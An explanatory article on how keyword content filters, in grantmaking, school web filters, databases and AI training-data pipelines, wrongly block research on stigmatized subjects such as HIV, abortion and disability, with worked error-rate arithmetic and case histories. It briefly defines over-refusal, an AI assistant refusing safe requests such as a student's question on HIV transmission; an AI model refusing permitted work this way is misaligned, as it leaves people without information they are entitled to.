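# Keyword content filters that block scientific and medical inquiry on stigmatized subjects

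## What a keyword filter is and how it can block research

A keyword filter is a program that acts on a text when it contains a listed word or phrase. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, cancelled a grant of nearly $200,000 to study dementia among Black women because of the phrase "structural racism", one of the agency's search terms. The trade publication Higher Ed Dive, which based its account on court documents, reports that the grant has since been restored under a court order.

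Most keyword filters are used outside grantmaking, on school and library networks, on social media, in advertising systems, in the preparation of text for training AI models and in front of AI assistants. They are usually meant to block pornography, abuse, fraud or dangerous instructions, but medicine and social research need many of the same words. A filter that blocks "anal" to keep out pornography also blocks a page on screening for anal cancer, and one that blocks racial slurs also blocks a historian's article on who used them and when.

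### Why filters exist

Operators use keyword filters mainly because people cannot check everything. A large social network takes in more text in a day than any staff could read, and a school cannot have a librarian watch every screen. Even the agencies that cancelled research grants had this problem on a smaller scale. They wanted to review their portfolios quickly and uniformly, and a word search let them do that.

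The law also encourages filtering. In the United States, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 makes filtering a condition of certain federal discounts for schools and libraries, and many countries hold platforms responsible for illegal material that they know about and leave up. Filters are also meant to prevent real harm. Adults use the internet to groom children, and some people goad strangers towards suicide or sell fake cures to the sick. Removing every filter would not serve researchers or patients well, since patients are among the people abusers and swindlers target.

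A keyword filter takes almost no computing power to run and needs no training data. Anyone who can get hold of its word list can read it line by line and dispute individual entries, which nobody can do with a trained model.

### The terms

A filter's *blocklist* is the set of words, phrases or web addresses it acts on. An office mail filter, for instance, might list "Cialis", an impotence drug that spammers often advertise. When a filter finds a match, it may delete the message, flag it for a person to review, or blank out the word and let the rest through.

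A *topic-level block* is a rule that blocks a whole subject, not only its harmful uses. If a chatbot refuses every message about suicide, it refuses a nurse asking about warning signs as well as someone looking for a method. Such a rule can use a word list or a *classifier*, a trained model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category such as "sexual" or "dangerous biology". The filter blocks a text if its score is above a set *threshold*. A leaflet on condoms might score 0.7 for "sexual", which would get it blocked at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8.

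Both kinds of system make mistakes, and an invented example shows how people measure them. Suppose a library's filter checks 1,000 web pages, of which 100 are pornographic. The *base rate*, the share of all pages that are harmful, is 10 per cent. One can also calculate a base rate for pages on a single subject, such as breasts. The filter stops 80 of the pornographic pages and 45 pages on matters like puberty and breast cancer, or 125 in total. Each of those 45 is a *wrongful block*, a legitimate text or request that a filter stops, which statisticians call a false positive. The filter's *recall*, the share of harmful pages that it stops, is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Its *precision*, the share of stopped pages that are harmful, is 80 out of 125, or 64 per cent. Its *false positive rate*, the share of legitimate pages that it stops, is 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent.

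A filter that wrongly blocks only 5 per cent of legitimate pages can still block most of the pages on one subject. Suppose it blocks 45 of 900 legitimate pages, and all 45 are among the 50 that deal with the body. A reader looking for health information then loses access to 90 per cent of those 50 pages.

*Over-refusal* is an AI assistant's refusal of a request that was safe to answer, such as a student's question about how HIV passes from mother to child. *Fallback* means handing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. If a classifier flags a virologist's question about cell entry, the virologist would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

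### Spelling accidents, shared words and deliberate exclusion

Wrongful blocks come about in three quite different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A *spelling accident* happens when a listed string of letters appears inside a harmless word, as "cialis" does in "specialist". In the classic case, from April 1996, Doug Blackie tried to register with the internet provider AOL from his home town of Scunthorpe, in northern England. The registration program rejected the name because its second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. According to RISKS Digest (1996), a bulletin on computer failures, Blackie found after discussion with AOL's staff that he could register from "Sconthorpe" instead. Programmers have called this the Scunthorpe problem ever since. The problem was still occurring in 2020, when a filter kept hashtags containing the surname of Dominic Cummings, an adviser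 to the British prime minister, off Twitter's list of trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* records that misspellings such as #cummnings trended in their place.

These stories are funny, which may be why they dominate popular accounts of filtering. They matter less for research, because the match is obviously a mistake and a programmer can often fix it by making the filter match whole words or by adding an exception for the town.

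A *shared word*, such as "sex", "trauma" or "suicide", is harder to filter correctly because the whole word, in its ordinary sense, appears in both harmful material and research. In 2003 a new spam filter at the House of Commons stopped emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which members were debating at the time. A rule about word boundaries would not have helped, because the bill was about sexual offences. Abbreviations can cause the same problem. "CP" stands for child pornography among people who trade in it and for cerebral palsy among people who have it, and in 2024 Facebook's filters acted against pages belonging to people with cerebral palsy. A person or program has to look at the rest of the text to tell the two uses apart.

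In *deliberate exclusion*, the filter targets the subject itself and works as intended. The cancelled dementia grant is an example. *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (Chemerinsky, Polsky, Cabraser and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence on behalf of University of California researchers who sued over the cancellations. It is an advocates' document, but its main exhibit is a set of facts that the agencies formally agreed to. NIH, the National Science Foundation and three other bodies accepted that they had designed their search terms to find grants that expressed, or that they presumed to express, viewpoints the administration no longer wished to fund. They also accepted that they had used a grant's subject as a stand-in for its viewpoint. The terms related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19, according to *White House admits it used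 keywords to kill billions* (Zinshtey, 2026).

A filter can wrongfully block legitimate research even when it works as its owners intend. The dementia grant was a hit by the owners' own measure, but NIH had already judged the project worth funding. The agencies also stipulated that they had ended none of the University of California grants for breaking their terms. The legitimacy of these studies does not depend on the dispute over discrimination. According to ProPublica's summary, the administration alleged that research connected with diversity, equity and inclusion may itself be discriminatory. Judge William Young, who ruled in a separate case that NIH's directives and terminations were illegal, called the terminations discrimination against racial minorities and LGBTQ people.

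A rough way to tell accidental blocks from intended ones is to ask whether the operator, shown the blocked text, would agree to restore it. AOL would have wanted to accept its customer from Scunthorpe, and a school would presumably want its pupils to have the page on breast cancer, but the grant agencies would have refused. Topic-level blocks fall in between, because a company that bars all talk of suicide may know that it is turning nurses away and accept this.

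A keyword filter meant to exclude certain subjects also catches unrelated work. Higher Ed Dive reports that the National Science Foundation's list had hundreds of terms, including "historically" and "biases", a word statisticians routinely use for skewed measurement. A more careful search would stop flagging the statisticians, but it would flag research on discrimination more reliably. The remedy for researchers who study discrimination has come from the courts. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the justices declined to hear the administration's appeal over grants from the Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities. That left in place a ruling that the cuts likely violated the First Amendment.

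### What makes a subject stigmatized

A *stigmatized subject* is a disease, identity or experience that exposes people linked to it to shame or discrimination, such as HIV, schizophrenia, being gay or having survived a rape. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 described stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and that reduces a whole person to a tainted one. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, shifted attention from the stigmatized person to the people who stigmatize them. They argue that stigma exists when people with power single out and label a difference, tie the label to a stereotype, set "them" apart from "us", and take status and opportunities away from those they have labelled. Unkind treatment without that power is not enough. Patients in a psychiatric programme may call certain staff "pill pushers", joke about them and avoid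 them, but this doesn't make the staff a stigmatized group, because the patients have no say over anyone's job or housing.

Link and Phelan describe an experiment that shows the effect of a label alone. Researchers gave people short descriptions of a person, randomly labeled either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. Readers who thought mental patients were dangerous tended to reject the person labeled a former mental patient, but their belief made no difference when the label was back pain. A keyword filter also responds to labels, with even less other information than those readers had.

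Keyword filters can do harm even when nobody involved is hostile. Link and Phelan borrow from the study of institutional racism the idea that ordinary practices can create disadvantage without any prejudiced individual. Their example is an illness that attracts less research money because of its stigma. Word lists fit this pattern well. Someone may put "gay" on a pornography blocklist only because the word is common on pornographic sites, but the filter still blocks a gay teenager looking for advice on HIV tests.

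Stigmatized subjects are also hard to filter by keyword because the same word is often a clinical term, an insult and a self-description. Doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as classes of intellectual disability. Cambridge University Press' *Ableist language and the euphemism treadmill* (2020) explains that a kinder term picks up the stigma of the thing it names, becomes an insult, and is replaced by another term that goes through the same process. "Mental retardation" is a later example. The Arc, an American organization for people with intellectual disabilities, dates its entry into professional use to the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 2010, a statute called Rosa's Law replaced it in federal language with "intellectual disability". A blocklist that includes the old term to catch insults will also catch half a century of medical papers that used it as a diagnosis.

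Some of these words name the person as well as the condition. Link and Phelan observe that someone *has* cancer or the flu but *is* "a schizophrenic". People can use such a word to abuse a stranger or to describe themselves. The National Library of Scotland's *Disability and Mental Health History*, a guide to old and new search terms, notes that "autistic" is ableist when used to describe a person without autism, and that some people with autism prefer "aspie" while others abhor it. A keyword list can only include a word or leave it out, so if the people it describes disagree about whether it is offensive, the list will fail some of them either way.

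### Where a filter can stop an inquiry

A filter can interfere with research or a search for medical knowledge at five points, and the person affected is much more likely to notice it at some than at others.

Loss of funding is the most visible kind of block. The University of California researchers got form letters, and the Science Foundation later gave the court a list of the grants it had ended, but did not specify which search terms had flagged which grant. Someone who asks an AI assistant a question can also see a refusal and try other words. If a weaker model answers instead, the switch is easier to miss when there is no notice.

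Filters can also block people who are looking for information. A student on a school network may see a notice that a page is blocked, but a search engine that omits a result gives no sign of the omission. The filter's role is even less clear in publishing and advertising. A clinic whose advertisement for HIV tests fails an automatic check usually learns that it broke some policy, but seldom which word triggered the rejection. A health educator whose post stays up but reaches almost nobody may assume the post was dull.

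Keyword filters are least visible in the training of AI models. Developers collect enormous amounts of web text and filter it before training starts. If a page on sexual health contains a listed word, the filter removes it without notifying the page's author or the people who later question the model.

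## How word matching works and why its errors gather on stigmatized subjects

A keyword filter takes every text through the same few steps. It tidies the text, looks for listed words, sometimes adds up what it has found, and then acts. Each step has settings, and many wrongful blocks come from a setting that looked sensible to whoever chose it. An invented sentence, of the kind that fills abstracts on sexual health, shows how this happens:

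> In our analysis of 412 MSM in Essex, condomless anal sex was associated with rectal gonorrhoea.

MSM is the usual abbreviation for men who have sex with men. Suppose the blocklist contains "sex", "anal" and "ass".

### One sentence, step by step

Filters usually begin by *normalizing* the text, or rewriting it in a standard form so that small differences in typing don't matter. The program changes capitals to lower case. It may also strip accents and punctuation, remove spaces, and change digits into the letters they resemble, so that "p0rn" becomes "porn". This catches people who disguise their words, but it also removes information that honest writers rely on. Changing capitals to lower case turns "AIDS" into "aids", as in hearing aids. Removing spaces catches someone who types "s e x", but it also produces a match in "this example".

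The crudest way to search the text is the *substring* match, which looks for the listed letters anywhere, including inside longer words. In the invented sentence, it matches "anal" and "sex" themselves, but also "analysis", "Essex" and "associated". F5Bot, a service that alerts people when a keyword appears on sites such as Reddit, does not allow substring matching for keywords of three characters or fewer because they would produce too many unwanted matches. "Sex", "gay" and "HIV" all have three letters, and "HIV" appears inside "archive".

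A *whole-word* match accepts a keyword only when it stands alone. *Auto Moderation*, part of the chat service Discord's technical documentation, describes this setting alongside looser ones that match words starting with, ending with or containing the keyword. Whole-word matching clears "analysis", "Essex" and "associated" but still flags "anal" and "sex". No matching method can clear those two, since the sentence is about anal sex.

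Whole-word matching also misses related words, such as "sexual" when the list contains only "sex", so list-makers often enter a *stem*, the shared beginning of related words. *US keywords*, a website that collects lists used by groups within the US government to search grants and websites, gives the example "enhancing divers", presumably meant to match both "diversity" and "diverse". It would also match a proposal on enhancing divers' safety. A stem such as "trans" would do more damage in medicine because it matches "transfusion" and "transmission", and a paper on HIV can hardly avoid the second word.

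The most flexible tool is the *regular expression*, a pattern that describes many strings at once. An operator can write one that matches the letters s, e and x in order, with at most one other character between neighbouring letters. This catches "s.e.x" and "s-e-x", but also the "se x" in "these x-rays". The operator can add exceptions, so that "sex" followed by "education" doesn't count, but has to think of each one beforehand.

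All these methods depend on the language of the text, but many filters ignore it. "Sex" is Swedish for "six", so a Swedish report of a trial that followed patients for six months contains a listed word wherever it gives the length of the follow-up. German medical students take a *Staatsexamen* (state examination), a compound that contains the same three letters where its two parts meet. In 2011 Chinese censors blocked searches for the surname Jiang during rumours that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died. The character also means "river", so searches for the Yangtze failed too.

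A filter that blocks on any single match would have stopped the invented sentence, but other filters add up a score. In the web filter e2guardian, each phrase has a weight, positive for bad subjects and negative for good ones, and the program blocks a page if the sum exceeds a limit. The settings file distributed by OpenWrt, a router software project, recommends a limit of 50 for young children, 100 for older children and 160 for young adults. With made-up weights of 40 for "sex", 50 for "anal" and minus 30 for "gonorrhoea", the sentence would score 60, so the filter would block the page for young children but not for older ones.

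Weights let a filter take some account of context. In *standalone spyware / content filter*, a message to a mailing list about school networks, Huck (2005) explained that with the right weights the filter DansGuardian would stop "dirty rotten sex" and probably pass "sex education classes", but warned that getting the weights right took an administrator a good deal of time. Huck had also used a cruder measure, blocking the word "game" to keep pupils from hogging the computers, and reported being very unpopular for three months as a result.

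Scores also depend on whether a filter counts a phrase each time it appears. Mako Networks' *Custom Phrases* describes a "Normal" mode in which a matching phrase adds its weight only once per page. If a filter instead adds the weight every time, a leaflet that uses "sex" ten times scores 400 for that word alone, which no plausible number of negative phrases could offset.

Last, the program acts on the result. The forum software Discourse blocks posts that contain certain listed words and flags posts that contain others, according to its *Watched Words Reference Guide*. A search engine or social network can leave the text up but rank it lower, so fewer people see it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes a much harsher filter, used to build C4, a body of web text for training AI models. It dropped a whole document if it contained even one listed word.

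Sending matches to a person is the mildest action, because a moderator could release the invented sentence in seconds. This only helps if the moderator is free to overrule the program. According to the summary in *US keywords*, *Nature* reported in June 2026 that NIH classes a grant application as "not clean" if it contains any of 235 disfavoured terms. Programme officers must then renegotiate the wording or scope with the applicant, or scrap the project. The summary mentions no option to dismiss a match as meaningless.

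### Acronyms

Acronyms cause errors at nearly every step of word matching. They are short, normalizing removes the capitals that distinguish them, and whole-word matching doesn't help because the same letters can stand for different things. "POC" means "point of care" to a clinician and "people of color" to someone searching for research on race.

CP Teens UK's *Facebook & Instagram* (2025) gives one charity's account of the trouble that "CP" caused people with cerebral palsy on Facebook. In April 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned the charity for 24 hours and then restricted it for a year, during which any post could have led to the loss of its pages. In October 2025 Meta banned it again, apparently permanently. Meta restored the pages in November, after 19 months of trouble, according to CP Teens UK's *We are reinstated on Facebook & Instagram!* By then a member of parliament,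 several other supporters and probably the BBC had contacted the company.

Meta also renamed the pages "Cerebral Palsy Teens UK", which spared the charity further confusion but didn't help anyone else who uses the abbreviation. In *Facebook charity page restored after ban mix-up*, Beech and Hunt report that the charity's founder, Ellie Simpson, thinks the software took "CP" to mean child pornography, but they quote no explanation from Meta. A reader commented on the article that a recent search for "CP Scotland" had brought up a message saying it looked like a search for something illegal, which fits Simpson's explanation.

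### Where the lists come from

Some lists are one person's idea of rude words, while others include terms because they often appear near explicit material. In November 2017, Twitter users found that searches for "bisexual" returned no photos or videos. The company said that it used a list of terms that "frequently appear alongside adult content", and that many of them were not explicit themselves, according to TheWrap's *Twitter Apologizes for Glitch Barring Search of Bisexual, Promises Imminent Fix* (2017). It admitted that the list was out of date and wrongly included words that people mostly use in other contexts.

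Building a list by association is a reasonable way to find unfamiliar slang, but it also adds the name of any group that pornographers mention often enough.

A good blocklist takes years to build, so operators borrow existing ones. Fabrice Prigent maintains a French collection called the UT1 blocklist, which schools use to control internet access. People and automated programs contribute to it, and Prigent updates it two or three times a week. Its adult section has about 3.7 million records. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how the developers of OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text, based their adult-material filter on that section. As a result, a site that a French school might sensibly block for ten-year-olds can also be missing from text that developers use to train AI models.

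People who check a borrowed blocklist tend to find mistakes. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports a test of a list of about 4.6 million addresses, originally meant for universities, on 832 million web pages. The list matched 6.04 million pages, or 0.73 per cent. The researchers then inspected by hand every address that had matched more than 4,000 times and found harmless sites, including blogging platforms and news sites about popular culture. Fewer than 100 sites were wrongly listed, roughly 0.002 per cent of the entries, but they were so large that they made up a significant part of everything the list removed. A list can therefore block many pages wrongly even when almost all its entries are correct. The inspection would also have missed a wrongly listed sexual health clinic with forty pages, because its site could never have reached 4,000 matches.

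Other developers knowingly accept such mistakes. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a blocklist that extends UT1 with any website where the share of pages containing a forbidden expression exceeds a small threshold. The developers set the threshold by hand, favored recall over precision to make their models' behavior less harmful, and acknowledged that the list included many harmless websites. Such a rule could exclude a hospital's entire website, including its pages on broken wrists, because of its pages on syphilis.

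Operators usually keep their lists secret, which is reasonable because spammers could use a published list to learn exactly which words to avoid. But people whose texts are blocked then have to guess which words triggered the filter. Twitter did not respond when Gizmodo asked what else was on its list for the article *Twitter Blocked ‘Bisexual’ Searches Because It Was Using a List of Words*. Several of the American grant lists became public only because NIH staff talked to Senate investigators or a lawsuit forced disclosure.

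### The word that POPLINE ignored

In 2008 the staff of POPLINE, the world's largest database on reproductive health, made its search engine ignore the word "abortion". The database held 360,000 to 400,000 records. The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health ran it with money from USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The law barred USAID from supporting abortion advocacy, but not abortion research. McKenna (2008), in *Database restricted "abortion" searches*, quotes an agency spokesperson who called abortion statistics and care "completely appropriate".

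The trouble began when USAID asked about material from *A: the Abortion Magazine*, whose winter issue presented abortion as a human right. According to McKenna, the agency had found two articles, and POPLINE's staff removed those and five more from the same issue. KPBS's *Magazine Led to Database's 'Abortion' Search Block* (2008) reports instead that all seven prompted the restriction. In late February the staff also added "abortion" to the database's *stop words*, words such as "a" and "the" that a search engine skips because they are too common to help. They did not tell the school's management, and USAID denies asking for the change.

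Once the program skipped "abortion", a search for that word alone gave it nothing to look for and returned no records. The database held nearly 25,000, according to the *Wired* article excerpted in Open Access News' *Johns Hopkins censors publicly-funded database* (2008). Readers who followed the instructions above the search box could not find them, but Walden (2008), in *Why is a Government-Funded Reproductive Health Database Blocking Users from Searching*, worked out two ways to reach them. A reader could use the browsing index, which failed in several web browsers, or type the word with an equals sign and quotation marks.

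Gloria Won, a librarian at the University of California, San Francisco, discovered the change on 31 March while updating a search for some researchers. She got fewer citations than she had in January, although databases normally grow. She still got some, probably because her search combined "abortion" with other terms. When she asked why the number had fallen, the database's manager, Debra Dickson, replied, "As a federally funded project, we decided this was best for now." American Libraries' *Librarians’ Outcry Returns “Abortion” to Federal Health Database* (2008) reports that Dickson suggested searching for "fertility control, postconception" and "pregnancy, unwanted" instead. Walden pointed out that the second is not a synonym, since some women carry unwanted pregnancies to term and others end wanted ones for medical reasons.

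Won and her supervisor alerted other medical librarians, and the press soon reported the story. On 4 April the school's dean, Michael Klag, ordered the staff to restore the term, and they did so within hours, as he recalls in Johns Hopkins Public Health's *Open Mike*. He later called the block an overreaction. A congressional committee wrote to the school and to USAID on 15 April, according to the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Restrictions on Government Databases* (2008).

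"Overreaction" is a fair description. Seven articles out of 25,000 is about 0.03 per cent, and by McKenna's account the staff had already deleted all seven before they blocked the word. After that, the block could only hide any advocacy that nobody had found yet, along with thousands of studies the funder had no objection to.

Won noticed the change only because she had an earlier count for comparison. Someone searching for the first time could have taken "no records found" to mean that the medical literature contained no such studies. A false result like this matters a good deal in a systematic review, where researchers try to collect every study on a question. *Women's Awareness and Knowledge of Abortion Laws*, for instance, drew on seven databases, including POPLINE, in 2014 and 2015. Had the stop word still been in place, its reviewers could have missed part of their evidence without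 knowing it.

### The conference that could not say "bone"

The Society of Vertebrate Paleontology held its annual meeting online in October 2020 because of the pandemic, and the audience could type questions after each talk. When Thomas Holtz, a tyrannosaur specialist at the University of Maryland, typed "Hell Creek Formation", a body of rock known for its dinosaur fossils, it appeared as "**** Creek Formation". Convey Services, which provided the platform, had included a ready-made profanity filter.

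The filter also banned "bone". Smithsonian magazine's *Hypersensitive Profanity Filter Censors ‘Bone’ at Paleontology Conference* lists "pubis", "stream", "stroke", "crack", "dyke", "erection" and "enlargement" among the other banned words. Nearly all of these are technical homographs, words with one meaning in a trade and another in slang. The pubis is a hip bone that helps distinguish the main groups of dinosaurs, a dyke is a sheet of rock that has cut through older rock, and taxonomists speak of the erection of a new genus. Brigid Christison, a master's student, said that in her field "we regularly find pubic bones in streams". Convey's chief executive said she had no idea why "bone" was on the list.

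Both "Wang" and "Johnson" are slang for the penis, but the filter banned only "Wang", presumably because whoever wrote the list recognized only Johnson as a surname. Jack Tseng, a paleontologist at Berkeley, pointed out that more than 90 million Chinese people have the surname Wang, including his doctoral adviser.

Participants got around the filter by writing Hell Creek as "Heck Creek", and Holtz started a shared spreadsheet of banned words. Over the week, the words gradually became usable again. Vice's *A Profanity Filter Banned the Word ‘Bone’ at a Paleontology Conference* quotes the society's president as saying that the provider fixed the list, but Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) says the society edited it. Christison hoped the filter would stop real slurs, so she did not want it removed altogether.

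Paleontology is not a stigmatized subject, so the episode shows that a shared vocabulary is enough to concentrate errors on one subject. But this error was unusually easy to fix. The asterisks made the blocking visible, hundreds of experts could see at once that it was absurd, and nobody was embarrassed to ask for "bone" to be allowed. A pupil who cannot open a page on anal warts is less likely to report it to the school's network administrator.

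Stories like these cannot show how common such errors are. Techdirt asks whether word lists cause as much trouble in general use, or whether specialists are more likely to notice it. Answering that would require counting wrongful blocks by subject, and an overall error rate is a poor substitute.

### An average that hides a subject

In a larger invented example than the library's 1,000 pages, a filter checks 1,000,000. Of these, 20,000 are harmful and 980,000 are legitimate, including 10,000 about preventing HIV. The keyword list flags most of the harmful pages and rarely flags ordinary ones, but it often flags the HIV pages because they are full of words like "anal" and "sex".

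| Pages | Number | Share blocked | Number blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20,000 | 80% | 16,000 |
| Legitimate, on HIV prevention | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Legitimate, on anything else | 970,000 | 0.6% | 5,820 |

The filter wrongly blocks 4,000 + 5,820 = 9,820 of the 980,000 legitimate pages, a false positive rate of 1.0 per cent. It blocks 25,820 pages in all, of which 16,000 are harmful, so its precision is 62 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the filter blocks four-fifths of harmful pages and lets through 99 out of 100 legitimate ones.

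HIV prevention accounts for about 1 per cent of the legitimate pages and 41 per cent of the wrongful blocks. A page on the subject is nearly 67 times as likely to be blocked as any other legitimate page. The overall rate conceals this because it is a weighted average, in which each subject's rate counts in proportion to the number of its pages:

(0.0102 × 40%) + (0.9898 × 0.6%) = 1.0%

A subject with few pages has little weight in the average, so the filter's error rate on that subject can vary widely without changing the overall rate much. The overall false positive rate would rise only to 1.6 per cent if the filter blocked all 10,000 HIV pages, and would fall to 0.6 per cent if it blocked none. A buyer who sees only the overall rate cannot tell which of these the filter does.

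Overall precision can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 100 of the harmful pages mention HIV prevention and that the filter blocks 80 of them. It then blocks 4,080 pages that deal with or mention the subject, of which only 80 are harmful. Precision is about 2 per cent for this subject, compared with 62 per cent overall, because so few of the pages on it are harmful. An operator who wants to know how a filter affects HIV information needs a sample of pages about HIV, since a random sample of 1,000 legitimate pages would contain only about ten.

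### Why long documents fare worse

If a single match is enough to stop a text, length alone makes a block more likely. Let *q* be the chance that any one word trips the filter. The chance that a word does not is 1 − *q*. If the words are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* words of a document pass is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one trips the filter is whatever remains:

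1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 0.0002, or one hit in 5,000 words on average, a 400-word web page has an 8 per cent chance of triggering the filter. A 6,000-word scientific paper has a 70 per cent chance, even though flagged words are no more frequent in it.

Document length greatly widens the gap between subjects. In the invented example above, 60 per cent of HIV pages got through. If those pages were 400 words long, a 6,000-word paper in the same vocabulary would be equivalent to fifteen of them, and its chance of passing would be 0.6 to the fifteenth power, or about 1 in 2,000. A paper of the same length on a subject where 99.4 per cent of short pages pass would get through 91 per cent of the time.

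The independence assumption is rough because words cluster. A paper on cancer screening that uses "anal" once may use it thirty times, while a paper on bridges is unlikely to use it at all. Hits are therefore concentrated in fewer documents than the formula implies. If they came in bursts of five, with the same average of one hit per 5,000 words, a 6,000-word paper would trip the filter about 21 per cent of the time instead of 70. The formula thus overstates the risk for an average long document but understates it for papers on stigmatized subjects, whose *q* is far above average.

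The assumption does hold fairly well for text that is close to random, which web pages contain a lot of. Lynch (2024), in *Filter only displayed HTML content*, reported that e2guardian had blocked a harmless piano website because of the strings "xxx" and "p0rn". Both were inside an image, which the page stored as a long run of letters and digits. That encoding uses 64 characters, so if the filter ignores case, the chance of "xxx" starting at any given position is about 1 in 33,000. An image of 100,000 characters, which is fairly small, would contain "xxx" by accident about 95 per cent of the time.

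An operator can reduce the length effect by requiring several different hits or by dividing the score by the number of words. But dividing the score lets someone hide a harmful paragraph in a long, harmless document. A filter for children might reasonably accept more wrongful blocks to prevent that, but this is much harder to justify for a database of journal articles.

### Why a list gets worse with age

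A word list usually works best when it is first switched on. People who trade in forbidden material learn which words are blocked and choose new ones, as criminals did when they began writing "CP" for "child pornography". Legitimate writers keep using the blocked words, so a smaller share of what the filter stops is harmful.

In the invented example, suppose that abusers change their wording until the filter catches only 40 per cent of harmful pages instead of 80. It now stops 8,000 harmful pages and the same 9,820 legitimate ones, so its precision falls from 62 to 45 per cent. At a recall of 10 per cent, precision would be 17 per cent. Adding the abusers' new words to the list restores recall for a time, but abusers often choose words because they are ordinary, so each addition also blocks more legitimate pages. Old entries tend to stay because removing one looks riskier than leaving it.

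Keyword lists become outdated faster for some material than for other material. Operators of commercial pornography sites want strangers to find their sites through search engines, so they have good reason to keep using plain words, while people who sell images of child abuse do not. A list can therefore keep working for years against commercial pornography while it becomes useless against child abuse images.

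Clinicians and researchers can't freely change their terms because other people have to find and compare their work. *One's life becomes even more miserable*, a systematic review of how health workers treat women who seek abortions, searched three medical databases using both free text and Medical Subject Headings, the standard index terms for medical articles. It also searched for reports outside the journals, using the keywords "disrespect", "abuse" and "abortion". A study that avoided the word "abuse" to get past a filter would have been harder for these reviewers to find, and its results might never have reached the doctors who rely on such reviews.

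Researchers change their words when enough money depends on it, and their descriptions become less accurate. In 2026 NIH staff were reviewing new and existing grant applications for "misalignment" with agency priorities and requiring changes. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026* describes this process as largely opaque. Arghavan Salles, a surgeon at Stanford, has studied sexual harassment in medicine for more than 15 years. She said she could no longer describe her research accurately because "gender", "equity" and "sexual harassment" would all be flagged, according to the ACLU's *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints* (2026), which announces a lawsuit over the screening.

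## Web filters in schools, libraries and homes

A web filter checks each page a reader asks for. Most filters look up the page's address in a list that the manufacturer has sorted by subject, and the school, library or parent chooses which subjects to block. Manufacturers have used word matching for much of the sorting, so its errors end up in the list, where readers cannot see them.

### How a web filter decides

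*Declaration of Paul Resnick* describes a filter used by a library district in Washington State. When a reader clicked on a link, the request passed through a small device in the branch library, which checked whether it held a recent rating for that address. The ratings came from the manufacturer, Fortinet, which reported that its database covered more than 30 million sites and two billion pages. Fortinet assigned each page to at most one of 76 categories, based on the page's dominant content, and the library chose which categories to block.

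In the early 2000s, filter manufacturers could not have people read all two billion pages on the web. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, reviewed the evidence on how they decided what to block. Geoffrey Nunberg, a Xerox researcher who testified as an expert witness, said that most filters classified pages automatically by their text, and that companies often blocked a whole site after looking at a handful of its pages. The companies admitted to employing between 8 and 40 human screeners each. Two products blocked www.the-strippers.com, the site of a firm that strips varnish from furniture.

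Some filters block the numerical address of the server that holds a site, which is cheaper than blocking the site by name. But many sites can share a server, so blocking one can block the others. In 2003 Benjamin Edelman, a researcher at Harvard, checked more than 20 million sites and found that 70 per cent were on servers that held at least 50 sites. One server held both a site advertising phone-sex jobs and a Christian news site.

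Other products of the period scanned the text of pages. I-Gear scored pages missing from its lists by weighted words, much as e2guardian does. CYBERsitter at first deleted listed words, so "The Catholic Church opposes homosexual marriage" became "The Catholic Church opposes marriage". It later blocked an Amnesty International report that at least 21 people had been killed or wounded in Indonesia and East Timor, because it classed the words "least 21" as "sexually explicit", according to its log.

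### What American law requires

American schools and libraries use filters largely because of the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA). According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), Congress passed the act after learning that library patrons, including minors, regularly searched for pornography and left it on screens or at printers where others saw it. To get the federal money tied to the act, schools and libraries must block images that are obscene or are child pornography, and must keep minors from images that are harmful to them. The act does not require anyone to block text, so it does not cover a written page about abortion or being gay.

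In 2002 a federal court in Pennsylvania struck down the part of the law that applied to libraries, after hearing evidence that four leading filters wrongly blocked at least a few thousand sites in a single test. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2003. Three other justices joined Chief Justice Rehnquist's main opinion, leaving it one short of a majority, according to the Court's records. *United States v. American Library Association*, from the Free Speech Center at MTSU, notes that the Court compared filtering to a library's choice of books. Unblocking was central to the result. The Court held that filters did not unduly limit the rights of people aged 17 and over as long as they could ask a library to unblock a site, according to *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), an investigation by the news organization The Markup.

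This does not help a fifteen-year-old at school. Under CIPA, the Federal Communications Commission can also refuse subsidies to a district that doesn't filter out pornography, but the law sets no penalty for filtering too much. A cautious administrator has a financial reason to block more than the law requires.

### The Kaiser study

While the library case was before the courts, the Henry J. Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health charity, paid for a large test of how filters affect access to health information. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, reported the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in December 2002.

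The researchers simulated a teenager's web searches. They took 24 common health queries from search logs, six each on illnesses unrelated to sex (such as diabetes), sexual body parts (breast cancer), sex itself (preventing pregnancy) and controversial subjects (abortion). They added six queries that looked for pornography. They ran all 30 queries through six search engines, which returned 3,987 sites. Two raters sorted these into 2,467 with health information, 516 with pornography and 1,004 with neither. They counted a site as pornography only if it showed genitals or a sexual act, seemed designed to arouse, and had no apparent educational or scientific purpose. The researchers also included 586 health sites that Yahoo and Google recommended for teenagers, which brought the health total to 3,053.

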